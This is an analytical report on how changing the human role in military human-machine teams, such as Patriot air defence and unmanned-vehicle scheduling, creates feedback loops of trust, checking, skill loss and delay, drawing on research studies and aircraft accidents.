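# How Changing the Human Role in Military Human-Machine Teams Creates Feedback Loops

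## Levels of human involvement and what a feedback loop is

A human-machine team consists of people and automated systems that share a task and depend on each other's output. Armed forces have used such teams in air defence for decades and now also use them in intelligence analysis and targeting. Commanders and designers decide how much the people do and when they step in, and often revise that decision. Each revision changes what the people see, practise and expect of the machine. That can change how the team performs later, which may prompt another revision. A feedback loop is a chain of effects that returns to its starting point in this way.

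Something similar happened with the US Army's Patriot air-defence missile system. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, tells its history in *Patriot Wars* (2017). When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army instructed crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War crews switched it on, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to work through each engagement, and the Army came out of the war with great confidence in it. In 2003 a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado. Commanders then had crews put their launchers on standby, so that a person again had to act before anything could fire.

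### In, on and out of the loop

Three common labels describe these arrangements. With a human in the loop, the machine acts only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a supervising person stops it. With a human out of the loop, it acts and no person can intervene in time. Patriot's semi-automatic mode keeps the human in the loop, and its automatic mode puts the human on the loop.

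Authors apply the labels differently. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia-style entry, treats "on the loop" as a synonym for semi-autonomous. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems (DoD, 2023) reserves "semi-autonomous" for weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected, and it counts a weapon that selects its own targets under supervision as autonomous. A reader told that a weapon has a human on the loop therefore cannot tell whether a person selects its targets. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

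Even with settled definitions, the labels would be too coarse, because each covers a whole system while the machine's share of the work varies from task to task. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, want definitions to name the functions in which a system has autonomy. Under the 2003 standby order, for example, Patriot's software stayed in automatic mode while its launchers waited for a person to act, so the human was on the loop according to the software's setting but in the loop according to the state of the launchers.

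The word "loop" also has two meanings, as *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) points out. In a control loop, readings flow from sensors and instructions flow back to the machinery. An information loop only keeps a person aware of events, and the person is not normally expected to act. Someone can be in one loop but not the other. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of the F/A-18 fighter. During a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, the US Navy wants pilots to watch closely but keep their hands off the stick, because manual correction makes a crash more likely.

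People with formal authority over a system may have little actual influence over what it does. Kahn argues that putting a human in the loop creates a false sense of security. Hawley goes further, arguing that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is effectively fully automated.

### Four functions, and the moment of involvement

A finer description starts from the work itself. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide it into four functions that designers can automate separately:

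- sensing, which they call information acquisition;
- analysis of that information;
- choice, meaning the selection of a decision or action;
- action, meaning carrying it out.

Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can have a different level for each. NASA training slides use cockpit collision warnings as an example. A display that shows all nearby traffic does little of the pilot's analysis, while one that shows only the most threatening aircraft does a lot of it. Choice has its own scale, and a system that orders the pilot to climb is near the top of it.

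Air-defence crews make such settings. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares Patriot with Aegis, the US Navy's ship-based counterpart. Crews of both systems can let the machine label a radar track as friendly, unknown or hostile from its position, its speed and its reply to an electronic friend-or-foe query, and still fire by hand. The degree of automation is how much of the four functions the machine does altogether, so it doesn't show how much of each one is automated. How the work is divided matters because operators who fire by hand at whatever the software has labelled hostile still control the action, but they have handed over most of the analysis behind it.

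Parasuraman and colleagues also observe that automation replaces some human work but also changes what people do, and can burden them with new coordination work. They therefore judge a design mainly by its effects on human performance, and secondarily by the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors.

Human involvement varies in timing as well as degree. Before the machine acts, a person can set the area it covers and the criteria for a threat. During the action, the person can approve a shot, veto it or, with Patriot, abort the missile in flight. Afterwards, the person can review the result and change the settings. Wilson and colleagues also ask whether the machine makes its suggestion before or after the person contributes, and whether it acts unless halted or only on instruction.

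The timing of human involvement can change even when its degree does not. For example, two image analysts might use identical software, but one marks suspected vehicles on a photograph before seeing the software's marks, while the other sees the software's marks first. The software does the same amount of analysis for both, and both make the final decision, but only the first analyst has an independent reading to compare with the software's. The time available also matters, because a supervisor who has only two seconds to use a veto is probably out of the loop in practice, even if formally on it.

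### Reinforcing loops, balancing loops and delay

In "human in the loop", the loop is the cycle of steps in a single action. The feedback loops in this report develop over many actions, through crews' habits and organisations' decisions.

A reinforcing loop amplifies the change that started it. A driver who follows a navigation app learns fewer streets and so needs the app more. The same loop can also reduce reliance on the app, because a driver who leaves it off learns the town and needs it less. A balancing loop counteracts the change that started it. When a room gets too warm, the thermostat cuts the heating and the room cools again.

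A quick way to tell a reinforcing loop from a balancing one is to count the links where more of one thing means less of the next. The loop is reinforcing if the number is even and balancing if it is odd. The navigation example has two such links, since more use of the app means less knowledge, and more knowledge means less use. The thermostat has one, since more warmth means less heating.

Delay is the time between a change and its effect further round the loop, and it can turn a good correction into a bad one. Someone in a shower adjusts the tap at each moment by exactly the error they feel. If the water is 10 degrees too hot and the tap works at once, a single adjustment fixes it. Now put a long pipe between tap and shower head, so that the bather always responds to the error of one moment earlier. With *e*(*t*) for the error at moment *t*, the rule becomes

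*e*(*t* + 1) = *e*(*t*) − *e*(*t* − 1)

If comfortable water suddenly turns hot, the errors are 0, 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10 and so on indefinitely. The bather follows the same rule in both cases, so the delay alone causes the swings.

Patriot's history may contain both kinds of loop. By Hawley's account, confidence in the automatic mode after the 1991 war came with less experienced crews and shorter training. Such crews are less able to overrule the machine, so they leave more to it, which looks like a reinforcing loop. The standby order looks like part of a balancing loop, since an error led to less automation, but it came twelve years after the war that had built the confidence. In *Controlling armed robots*, Hawley describes the Army as backing away from fully automatic use only slowly, even after 25 years' experience.

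### Trust, checking and reliance

These feedback loops depend largely on how people treat a machine's output. Automation bias is relying on an automated recommendation, or the absence of one, more than the evidence warrants. Kahn and colleagues describe two forms of it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. For example, a sentry notices movement at the fence but does nothing because the motion sensor did not go off. In an error of commission, a person follows a machine's incorrect direction, such as when a sentry has a clear view of a farmer but treats the farmer as an intruder because the software reports one.

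Complacency is checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants, so a crew can be complacent for months before anything goes wrong. Hawley notes that long stretches of successful operation tend to cause it.

Both definitions depend on the word "warrants", which a simple calculation helps to clarify. Suppose a check takes 5 units of effort and catches every error, while an uncaught error does harm equivalent to 1,000 units. If the machine errs once in 100 outputs, a check prevents 10 units of harm on average and is worth making. If it errs once in 1,000, a check prevents only 1 unit and is not. A crew that checks less as its machine improves may therefore simply be learning. In air defence, both errors and checks can do far more harm, because an error can kill a friendly pilot and the seconds spent on a check can let a missile through. The right amount of checking is therefore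 hard to state, and researchers should be slow to call a particular crew complacent.

Reliance is the share of machine outputs that a person uses without an independent check. An analyst who forwards 150 of 200 recommendations without checking them has a reliance of 75 percent. Reliance describes behaviour and can differ from trust. An analyst who doubts the software may still rely on it heavily if there are only twenty seconds to review each recommendation.

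Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is in a given situation. Hawley says crews have to build it gradually from experience and that it is always specific to the situation. If software correctly identifies 99% of ballistic missiles but 80% of aircraft in crowded airspace, a crew that expects 95% accuracy everywhere trusts it too much with aircraft and slightly too little with missiles.

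Too little trust can also cause harm. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice even when following it would give better results. Hawley warns that operators who control the system too tightly during a mass missile attack could be overwhelmed. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner although the ship's Aegis system had identified the aircraft correctly. Kahn and colleagues cite this as a case of harm from bias against automation. It is a doubtful example of aversion in the strict sense because, by their own account, the crew seem to have missed the correct information under stress rather than rejected it.

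### Decision support, weapons and the targeting process

All of this applies to both decision-support systems and autonomous weapons. A decision-support system gives a person information or recommendations, such as a ranked list of suspected launch sites, which the person may accept or reject. An autonomous weapon, as DoD defines it, can select and engage targets without further intervention once an operator has activated it. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), counts Patriot, Aegis, the Phalanx ship-defence gun and Harpy-class loitering munitions among the systems that have long been able to do this under defined conditions.

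DoD distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by who selects the target, meaning who identifies an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. A specific group can be a particular formation of tanks, but not a model of tank. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot and steer itself to the target, as long as the operator makes the selection. If the operator nearly always selects what the machine points out, the weapon differs little in practice from an autonomous one. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* accordingly treats advisory software as a neglected source of military risk, with overreliance among the dangers.

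People can take part in every stage of targeting. Lundgren and Wood use a standard six-step breakdown: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Before the first step, commanders set the objective and the rules of engagement. Analysts search sensor data to find a possible target and fix its position, and operators then track it. Someone with the authority judges whether it is a valid target and chooses how to attack it. A crew fires, sometimes with the option to abort, and analysts assess the result. In a Patriot unit, the crew at the control station shares this work with a battalion headquarters and an Air Force authority that grants permission to engage. Machines can take over any step, but the consequences depend on which one. Lundgren and Wood consider it much less fraught for a machine to track a target that a person has found than for a machine to find the target and hand the tracking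 to a person. The last step also affects the first, because analysts use the assessment of one strike when they look for the next target. A mistaken assessment can therefore mislead them.

### What counts as evidence of a loop

To show that a feedback loop exists, a researcher needs to observe repeated rounds in which earlier outcomes change later behaviour. An experiment in which people accept one wrong recommendation shows only a biased decision, even if the effect is strong.

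Suppose researchers give twenty crews the same software for ten sessions. In the fifth session, they plant an error in the recommendations to ten crews chosen at random. If these crews check more than the others in the sixth session, an outcome has changed behaviour, which is half of a loop. To show the other half, the researchers would have to find that the extra checking changes later outcomes, for instance by catching more errors or delaying more shots, and that those outcomes again change how much the crews check.

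Weaker evidence is much more common. A trend alone is ambiguous, since crews may check less by the tenth session because they are tired or more practised, or because the software has improved. Comparisons between groups are also ambiguous. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues in which experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones. Years of dependable automation might have made the experienced pilots less vigilant, but the two groups may have differed in other ways. By contrast, the same paper cites research on mammograms in which less experienced radiologists were more willing to follow the software.

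Expectations are even weaker evidence. Practitioners interviewed in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) widely expect humans to move from in the loop to on the loop, and one from the energy industry describes gradually releasing the human as confidence builds. This is a forecast of a reinforcing loop that no one has yet observed.

Patriot's history does have the repeated rounds, but it has no comparison group, and the software, threats and crews all changed between 1991 and 2003. Hawley, whose account links the events, had been warning the Army about automatic mode since 1992, so he knows the case unusually well but also has a stake in one interpretation of it.

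## Models of how trust, attention, skill and data feed back on each other

A causal model splits a feedback loop into links that researchers can test separately, such as the link from confidence to shorter training in Patriot's history. Researchers and commentators have described four loops in human-machine teams, involving trust, skill, workload and data. In each loop, some links have been measured and others assumed.

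### Trust follows perceived performance

In 1992, Lee and Moray published an experiment in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could choose between automatic and manual control. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, review this and later work. They report that trust did not drop all at once after a fault, and that it recovered only gradually. A simple equation describes this pattern:

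*T*(*t* + 1) = *T*(*t*) + *a*[*P*(*t*) − *T*(*t*)]

Here *T* is trust and *P* is the performance the operator perceives, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The number *a*, also between 0 and 1, sets how quickly trust moves towards perceived performance. For example, trust might be at 0.9 when perceived performance drops to 0.5 and stays there. If *a* is 0.5, trust falls to 0.7, then 0.6, then 0.55. If *a* is only 0.1, trust is still 0.86 after one round and takes about seven rounds to fall halfway to 0.5.

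*Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) uses essentially this equation, with a random term added. In this model, self-confidence follows an equation of the same form, driven by how well operators believe they can do the job by hand. Operators switch between manual and automatic control when the difference between trust and self-confidence passes a threshold.

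The trust equation becomes a loop because operators usually judge a system by the errors they notice, and the errors they notice depend on how much they check. If *P* came instead from an independent source, such as a test report, trust would settle at that value.

### Checking less makes a system look better

In a hypothetical example, a system makes 100 recommendations and 10 are wrong, so its real accuracy is 90%. Operators catch 90% of the errors in the recommendations they check. An operator who checks all 100 catches 9 errors and misses 1, so the system appears to be 91% accurate. A second operator checks a random 20, which contain 2 errors on average, and catches 1.8 of them. The other 8.2 errors go unnoticed, so the system appears to be 98.2% accurate.

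If *c* is the share of recommendations that the operator checks, perceived performance in this example is

*P* = 1 − 0.09*c*

Less checking therefore raises *P*, which raises trust. If higher trust also leads to less checking, the two form a reinforcing loop, in which each reduction in checking raises trust further.

Whether a crew ends up checking almost nothing or everything depends on how much more it checks when it expects more errors. Suppose one crew expects 5 errors in every 100 recommendations and makes 5 checks for each expected error. It checks 25 recommendations and finds 2.25 errors on average. Because this is fewer than it expected, it trusts the system more and checks less, finding even fewer errors, until it checks almost nothing. A second crew also expects 5 errors but makes 15 checks for each. It checks 75 recommendations, finds 6.75 errors on average and trusts the system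 less, so it checks more, until it checks everything. With these figures, the dividing line between the two outcomes is about 11 checks per expected error.

The loop's weakest assumption is that people count unchecked recommendations as correct. The operator who checked 20 recommendations and found 1.8 errors could divide 1.8 by 20, get an error rate of 9%, and estimate the same 91% accuracy as the operator who checked everything. The loop depends on people not making this calculation. They may not, especially if they never record how much they checked. Lee and See say only that people may monitor highly trusted automation less often, and that trust may therefore keep growing despite occasional faults. They cite a single experiment for the drop in monitoring, and later laboratory studies of complacency examine this link more closely.

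### An unused system cannot regain trust

A visible error can start the loop in the opposite direction. Suppose an operator uses the machine only when trust in it exceeds self-confidence, and starts with trust at 0.9 and self-confidence at 0.8. The machine then fails, and *P* is 0.5 for one round. With *a* at 0.5, trust drops to 0.7 and the operator takes over by hand. Trust then stays at 0.7, because the operator cannot watch the machine perform while it is off. If the operator could still see it performing at 0.95, trust would recover to 0.825 in the next round and the operator would switch it back on.

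Gao and Lee distinguish automation that people can observe at any time from automation that they can judge only by using it. Air traffic controllers can see how well a radar is working even when they ignore its information, but people can judge a photocopier's automatic sorter only by using it. The same distinction applies to an air-defence crew. A crew that distrusts the software's labels for radar tracks can still compare them with later identifications. But if it turns off automatic firing, it learns little about how well the system would have fired, unless the software logs the shots it would have taken.

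When Gao and Lee simulated a fault followed by a full repair, operators returned fairly quickly to automation that they could observe at any time, but tended to stay with manual control when they could judge the automation only by using it. Gao and Lee suggest that this may explain why earlier experiments conflict. In some, people promptly went back to the automation after a failure, but in Lee and Moray's experiment, where the automation controlled a pump, trust never fully recovered.

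Feedback can also widen small initial differences in trust. Lee and See describe two operators whose trust differs only slightly at the start. One engages the automation, sees it work and comes to trust it more, while the other works by hand and may trust it less over time. They also warn that reliance becomes unstable when trust lags behind the machine's current ability.

The equation is better supported than the trap. Lee and See report that a time-series version of it accounted for 60 to 86% of the variance in people's reliance on automation in Lee and Moray's 1994 work. Gao and Lee compared their model with an experiment in which 24 people ran a simulated juice pasteuriser for three days, with faults of growing size in either the automatic or the manual controls. They measured reliance as the share of time people spent in automatic control. The model accounted for 74 to 79% of the variance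 in the experiment's four conditions.

This is a good fit, but Gao and Lee chose the parameters partly by searching for values that matched the same data. The data also provide little evidence about how fast trust changes. In one condition, the model accounts for 79% of the variance with *a* set to 0.5 and 77% with *a* set to 1, which removes the inertia.

The experiment did not test the disuse trap, because every four-minute trial began in automatic control and so participants observed the automation each time. Gao and Lee also modelled the automation as always observable. Their simulation shows people staying with manual control, but this result follows from their assumptions. The main experimental support for the trap is the incomplete recovery that Lee and Moray found, which could have other causes.

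### Skills fade without practice

Gao and Lee's model takes an operator's manual ability as given, so it does not decline through lack of practice. That decline is central to Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which deals mainly with industrial plants and takes some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate what they can and leave people to watch the system and take over when something goes wrong. Those people then rarely control the process by hand, so their skills deteriorate, particularly their sense of how strongly to act and when.

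An experienced operator can move a plant's output smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and swings around the target. Bainbridge argues that a formerly experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one after a long period of watching. Such an operator has to wait for the result of each action and cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own misjudgement. Each correction adds to the workload. The process is also already behaving abnormally at this point, so taking over requires more skill than routine control did.

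Knowledge fades as well, because people recall best what they use often. They learn how a system behaves mostly by acting on it and seeing what happens. They also need an up-to-date picture of the system's state, which someone who must take over in seconds does not have. Bainbridge notes that manual operators may come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process is doing.

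The loss of manual skills may stay hidden for years. The first supervisors of an automated plant have often run it by hand and still benefit from those skills, but their successors never had the chance to learn them. A trial with the first supervisors could therefore make the new arrangement look safer than it will be under their successors. The same concern would apply to an air-defence unit whose senior operators learned on a less automated system.

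The loop is reinforcing only if poor takeovers also lead to more automation. Managers might see an operator handle an emergency badly, conclude that people are unreliable and automate more of the task, leaving operators even less practice. Bainbridge describes designers who consider operators unreliable and want to remove them from the system, but she treats this attitude as a reason for automating in the first place and does not show that poor takeovers cause it.

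That return link is the weakest, because an organisation could equally respond to a bad takeover with more training, which would make the loop balancing. Operators may also resist, as at a plant Bainbridge knew of where the night shift switched to manual control unless managers were present. She concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people seldom have to intervene in them.

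Her paper is mostly argument. The studies she cites on changing a plant's output compare experienced operators with inexperienced ones, so they show how much skill matters but not how fast a person loses it. Her evidence on monitoring is more direct. Older experiments found that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. But this is a limit on attention within one session, and it would exist even if skill never faded.

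### Time pressure and delegation

People may also delegate because they lack time, even if they trust the machine no more than before. Suppose that reviewing a recommendation takes 30 seconds, so that one person can review 120 in an hour. If the system produces 100 an hour, the person can check them all. If it produces 200, at least 80 go unchecked. The share checked falls to 60%, and with the error rates from the earlier illustration, perceived accuracy rises from 91% to 94.6%. The extra output makes the system look more accurate, so people may come to trust it more.

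In the short run, delegation is part of a balancing loop, because it relieves the overload that caused it. Over the longer term, if commanders use the saved time to pursue more targets, or if an opponent speeds up in response, the workload returns and the crew delegates again.

*The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, presents this pressure as a reason to delegate. It argues that the whole cycle runs at human speed as long as a person makes the decision, and that adversaries are moving faster towards machine speed. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, a commentary from the US National Defense University, see the same pressure as a danger, because the tempo of operations leaves operators less time to think and the software has already ranked and filtered the options they see.

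Taking work back from the machine can also add to operators' workload without improving performance. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which a computer aid made performance worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work. In *Modeling the Impact of Operator Trust*, Gao, Clare and colleagues analysed a simulated search-and-rescue mission in which an automated planner directed several robots. Operators took manual control when they lost trust in the planner. Those who rarely intervened performed worst, but those who intervened most often reported a higher workload and performed no better than those who intervened moderately.

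Experiments therefore support the links between trust, manual control and workload. The evidence that delegation leads back to a faster tempo is much weaker, because that link depends on choices by commanders and opponents that no operator experiment includes. Both commentaries assert the link without data. The formal models also treat speed incompletely. According to *A System Dynamics Model for Human Trust in Automation*, some models make trust depend on a machine's reliability and others on its speed, although a mission may need both.

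### A model of one operator and several unmanned vehicles

Clare (2013) combined trust and workload in a single simulation for *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Mary Cummings at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In the simulation, one operator supervises a team of unmanned vehicles searching an area for targets. An automated scheduler assigns tasks to the vehicles, and the operator can add search tasks or request a new schedule. The model calculates how trust, workload and the area searched change from moment to moment.

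One model of an operator working with an automated scheduler contains a balancing loop based on trust. When the search slows down, the operator notices after a delay that performance is below expectations, trusts the scheduler less and adds more search tasks, which speeds the search up again. A reinforcing loop counteracts this. Operators who watch a slow search for long enough come to expect it, so they stop seeing a problem and leave the scheduler alone. Another reinforcing loop begins when operators are busy more than 70% of the time. Their interventions become less effective, performance drops, and they respond by intervening even more.

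Clare built the model on data from 30 people who each flew two simulated 20-minute missions. Operators could improve on the imperfect scheduler. In a comparison mission where the operator accepted every schedule and added no search tasks, the vehicles covered 56.2% of the area. Participants averaged 61.7%, and the best-performing group of missions averaged 76.6%. In those missions operators added 4.4 search tasks every two minutes, compared with 2.4 in the worst group, and were less satisfied with the scheduler's plans. Clare attributes this to the best operators reaching an appropriately low level of trust early on.

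After fitting the model to these missions, Clare compared it with two further experiments, one on the same simulator and one with simulated search-and-rescue robots. He then used it to predict how changing operators' initial trust would affect the search, and ran a new experiment to test the prediction. *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* describes this experiment, in which the researchers primed three groups of operators to different levels of trust. People who often played computer games were prone to trust the scheduler too much. Among these players, those primed towards lower trust performed 10% better than those primed towards higher trust. Clare reports that the model had predicted the effects of priming accurately.

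A successful prediction is stronger evidence than a fit to existing data, and this one supports the path from initial trust to performance. There is much less evidence for the return path, from performance back to trust during the mission, because Clare had no direct measure of trust in the original experiment and instead used satisfaction ratings that participants gave after each mission. Operators who gave low ratings also added more search tasks. Low trust may have made them intervene, or having to intervene so often may have made them dissatisfied.

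The simulator did record search tasks, requests for new schedules, the area covered and how busy the operator was. Other parts of the model rest on assumption or thin data:

- Operators perceive the speed of the search accurately, although late.
- Their expectations drift gradually towards the performance they perceive.
- The effect of extra search tasks on coverage follows a curve with four adjustable parameters. Clare drew it through three points, one of which is the average of all missions and so includes the other two groups.
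- The 70% threshold for overload comes from earlier studies. The original participants were busy about 60% of the time at the start of a mission and 30% at the end, so on average they never reached it.

DST Group, Australia's defence research organisation, has replicated the simulation. The replication makes the equations easier to examine but adds no new evidence about operators. The benefit of low trust is specific to this scheduler, whose search people could improve. With a scheduler they could not improve, the same priming might well make performance worse.

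### Approvals that become data

An organisation's records can also create a feedback loop. Annett and Giordano argue that commanders often see the effects of an operation through the same data systems that informed the decision, so they infer outcomes instead of observing them. Suppose software identifies a building as a command post and a commander orders a strike. An assessment based on the same database then records a destroyed command post. That record makes the next identification nearby look more plausible, although nobody has confirmed what was in the building. Annett and Giordano call such a decision loop "self-referential" and expect it to reinforce its own assumptions and spread errors.

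Final approval by a person may do little to stop this. In a later opinion piece for Breaking Defense (2026), the same two authors argue that approval comes too late, because algorithms may already have influenced where forces are and which targets have priority. An operator can reject a wrong target on the screen but can't notice a better one that the software ranked too low to display. Perceived accuracy therefore doesn't account for these omissions, however carefully the operator checks.

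A system might also store the approvals as data and later use them as inputs or as training labels, which are the marked examples from which software learns. In the example of 100 recommendations, suppose the system archives every one the operator does not reject as a confirmed case. If the operator checks them all, the archive gains 91 cases, of which 1 is wrong. If the operator checks only a fifth, it gains 98.2 cases, of which 8.2 are wrong, so the share of wrong cases rises from about 1% to more than 8%.

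These percentages could understate the effect on later recommendations. If all 10 errors were of the same kind, such as the software mistaking water tankers for fuel trucks, the records after full checking would hold 9 rejections of this mistake and 1 confirmation, and retraining on them would tend to correct it. After partial checking, the records would hold 1.8 rejections and 8.2 confirmations, and retraining would tend to entrench the mistake.

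The archive would also make the problem hard to detect. A new version of the software that agreed with all 98.2 stored cases would score 100% against the archive but be right about only 90 of them, or roughly 92%. If the 100% score raised trust and operators checked even less, more errors would enter the archive in the next round, and the data loop would strengthen the trust loop.

This outcome depends on the kind of errors and on how the organisation keeps its records. If the errors were unrelated, the software would have no consistent mistake to learn. If the archive included only checked cases, it would gain 18.2 cases in the partial-checking example, of which 0.2 would be wrong, the same 1% error rate as after full checking. Reports from people on the ground could also correct false entries if they reached the archive.

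The link from approval to reuse is the weakest. In their commentary, Annett and Giordano present no data, name no system in which the loop has occurred, and do not discuss approvals as training labels. To establish the loop, a researcher would need to trace particular unchecked approvals into a later version of the software or its inputs and show that they changed its recommendations.

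## Control theory and swarm studies on the timing of human intervention

The bather in the shower example kept overshooting because each correction responded to an error one moment old. The strength of the correction matters too. With *x* for the error and *k* for the strength, the rule becomes

*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) − *k* · *x*(*t* − 1)

The bather's *k* was 1, which kept the swings going for ever. If *k* is 0.25 and the first two errors are 10 and 10, the next four are 7.5, 5, 3.1 and 1.9, and the error dies away without overshooting. If *k* is between 0.25 and 1, the error swings back and forth but shrinks. If *k* is above 1, the swings grow. With *k* at 1.2 and the same first two errors, the next five are −2, −14, −11.6, 5.2 and 19.1.

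The longer the delay, the gentler the corrections must be. With no delay, the error dies away for any *k* between 0 and 2. With a delay of one moment, *k* must stay below 1, with two moments below about 0.62, and with three below about 0.45. A strength of 0.7 works with a delay of one moment but makes the error grow with a delay of two. If the response becomes slower, an operator can therefore destabilise the system even when they correct in the right direction and by an amount that used to work.

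### Pilot-induced oscillation

In a pilot-induced oscillation, the pilot's inputs and the aircraft's response get out of step, so that a push meant to stop the nose rising takes effect when the nose is already falling. Pilots have had this problem since the Wright brothers' first aircraft, according to Klyde's doctoral thesis, *Pilot-Induced Oscillations and Control Surface Rate Limiting* (2022). *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997), a National Research Council study for NASA, uses the term "pilot-involved" instead, because most severe cases result from flaws in the aircraft's design. Investigators can often find a sequence of actions that would have saved the aircraft, but a pilot usually can't work it out in the seconds available.

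In January 1960 a T-38 jet trainer began to oscillate slightly in pitch while the pilot was applying no force to the stick, because of a fault in the system that automatically steadied the aircraft. The pilot switched that system off and tried to steady the aircraft by hand. Within about a cycle the swings reached 5 g in each direction, and they later grew to 8 g, close to the aircraft's design limits. The swings ended when the pilot stopped trying to control them.

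Delay can also grow during an oscillation. The control surfaces on the wings and tail can move only so fast. They follow small stick movements closely but lag when the pilot demands faster movement than they can manage, and the size of the lag depends on how much the pilot demands. A pilot who responds to the sluggishness with larger stick movements makes the lag worse, which is a reinforcing loop. In fly-by-wire aircraft, where a computer carries the pilot's commands to the surfaces, the stick may give no sign that the surfaces have reached their maximum speed.

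The onset can be sudden. *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience* (1997), a chapter of the same study, describes a refuelling test with an F-14 whose backup control system cut the tail's maximum speed from 35 to 10 degrees a second. The team approached the tanker in stages, and the aircraft handled well to within about 5 feet of the refuelling basket, which gave no warning that on contact it would pitch up violently and roll until its wings were vertical. In a later test, the pilot's inputs tripled in the last seconds, as the task changed from holding formation within feet to placing a probe within inches.

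The prototype YF-22 fighter crashed on 25 April 1992, when its response to the stick became both stronger and more delayed. During a low pass, the pilot raised the landing gear with thrust vectoring on, although the test procedures required it to be off at low altitude. Raising the gear automatically changed how strongly the aircraft responded to the stick. The aircraft swung up and down four or five times from a height of about 40 feet and hit the runway, but the pilot survived. The Council notes that pilots in precise tasks typically work with a margin of about 1.5, so a 50% increase in overall strength is enough to sustain an oscillation.

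The flight recording shows the tail moving about 20 degrees each way at up to 60 degrees a second. A full sweep therefore took at least 0.67 seconds, and half an oscillation lasted about 0.75 seconds, so the tail was moving at its maximum speed for nearly the whole event. The pilot thought at first that something had broken, but nothing had, and investigators could not reproduce the oscillation with pilots in a simulator.

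Sweden lost two early JAS 39 Gripen fighters in a similar way. *The Gripen*, an account by the aviation museum Aeroseum, describes how the first prototype began to swing violently from side to side as it came in to land from its sixth flight, on 2 February 1989. It crashed. The same test pilot was flying when a second Gripen crashed during a display over Stockholm on 8 August 1993. *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), by Sweden's accident investigation board, SHK, attributes both crashes to flaws in the control system.

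The pilot was coming out of a slow left turn and moved the stick right to level the wings. An automatic trim function had disconnected during the turn, as designed, so the pilot was already holding the stick about 2 degrees to the right. A movement about the same size as in rehearsal now took the stick to its limit, and the aircraft rolled much faster. The control surfaces reached their maximum speed, and the delay between a pitch command and the response rose from under 100 milliseconds to about 800. Within about 2.5 seconds, the pitch swings were beyond control. The pilot ejected unhurt, and about 15 people on the ground reported injuries, mostly minor.

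The aircraft had a warning for this condition, but it appeared only after the pilot had lost control. Engineers had delayed all the aircraft's warnings by about a second to reduce false alarms, without analysing how the delay would affect each one. Saab, the manufacturer, knew that extreme stick movements could make the aircraft pitch up too far, but judged that pilots would not fly that way. In one set of landing tests, all three pilots had moved the stick less in the simulator than in real flight, so the simulator results understated the risk.

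These cases are strong evidence of a loop, because the recordings show each response changing the next input. The remedies support this explanation. According to Flight International, Saab added 11 software filters that limit stick commands as the control surfaces near their maximum speed and remove the lag when a pilot reverses the stick quickly. Klyde flight-tested a system that weakens the pilot's commands and pushes back on the stick when the surfaces fall behind. Together, the two measures significantly reduced losses of control.

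### Letting a swarm settle

A swarm is a group of robots that coordinate by simple local rules, such as matching their neighbours' direction. It responds slowly because each command has to spread through the group. Research on single robots usually asks how long an operator can neglect one before its performance drops. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) cites an experiment with four control systems in which greater robot autonomy allowed longer neglect with less loss of performance. Neglecting a swarm, however, can improve its performance for a while.

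Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) called this effect "neglect benevolence" in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency*. A later paper, *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, formally defines it as a performance benefit from waiting between commands. *J*(*w*) is the total time the swarm takes to reach its goal when the operator waits for time *w* before giving the second command. Waiting helps if *J*(*w*) is less than *J*(0) for some *w* above zero, and the best wait is the *w* that minimizes *J*(*w*).

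In a hypothetical swarm, the robots stand 2 metres apart and close half the gap to their commanded spacing every minute. The operator has just ordered 18 metres but now wants 10. If the operator sends the new command immediately, the spacing after each minute is 6, 8, 9 and 9.5 metres, so the swarm takes 4 minutes to come within half a metre of the goal. If the operator waits one minute, the first command brings the robots to 10 metres, and the new command holds them there. If the operator waits two minutes, the robots reach 14 metres, and coming within half a metre of the goal takes 5 minutes in total. The best time to wait depends on the swarm's state, and waiting too long can be worse than not waiting at all.

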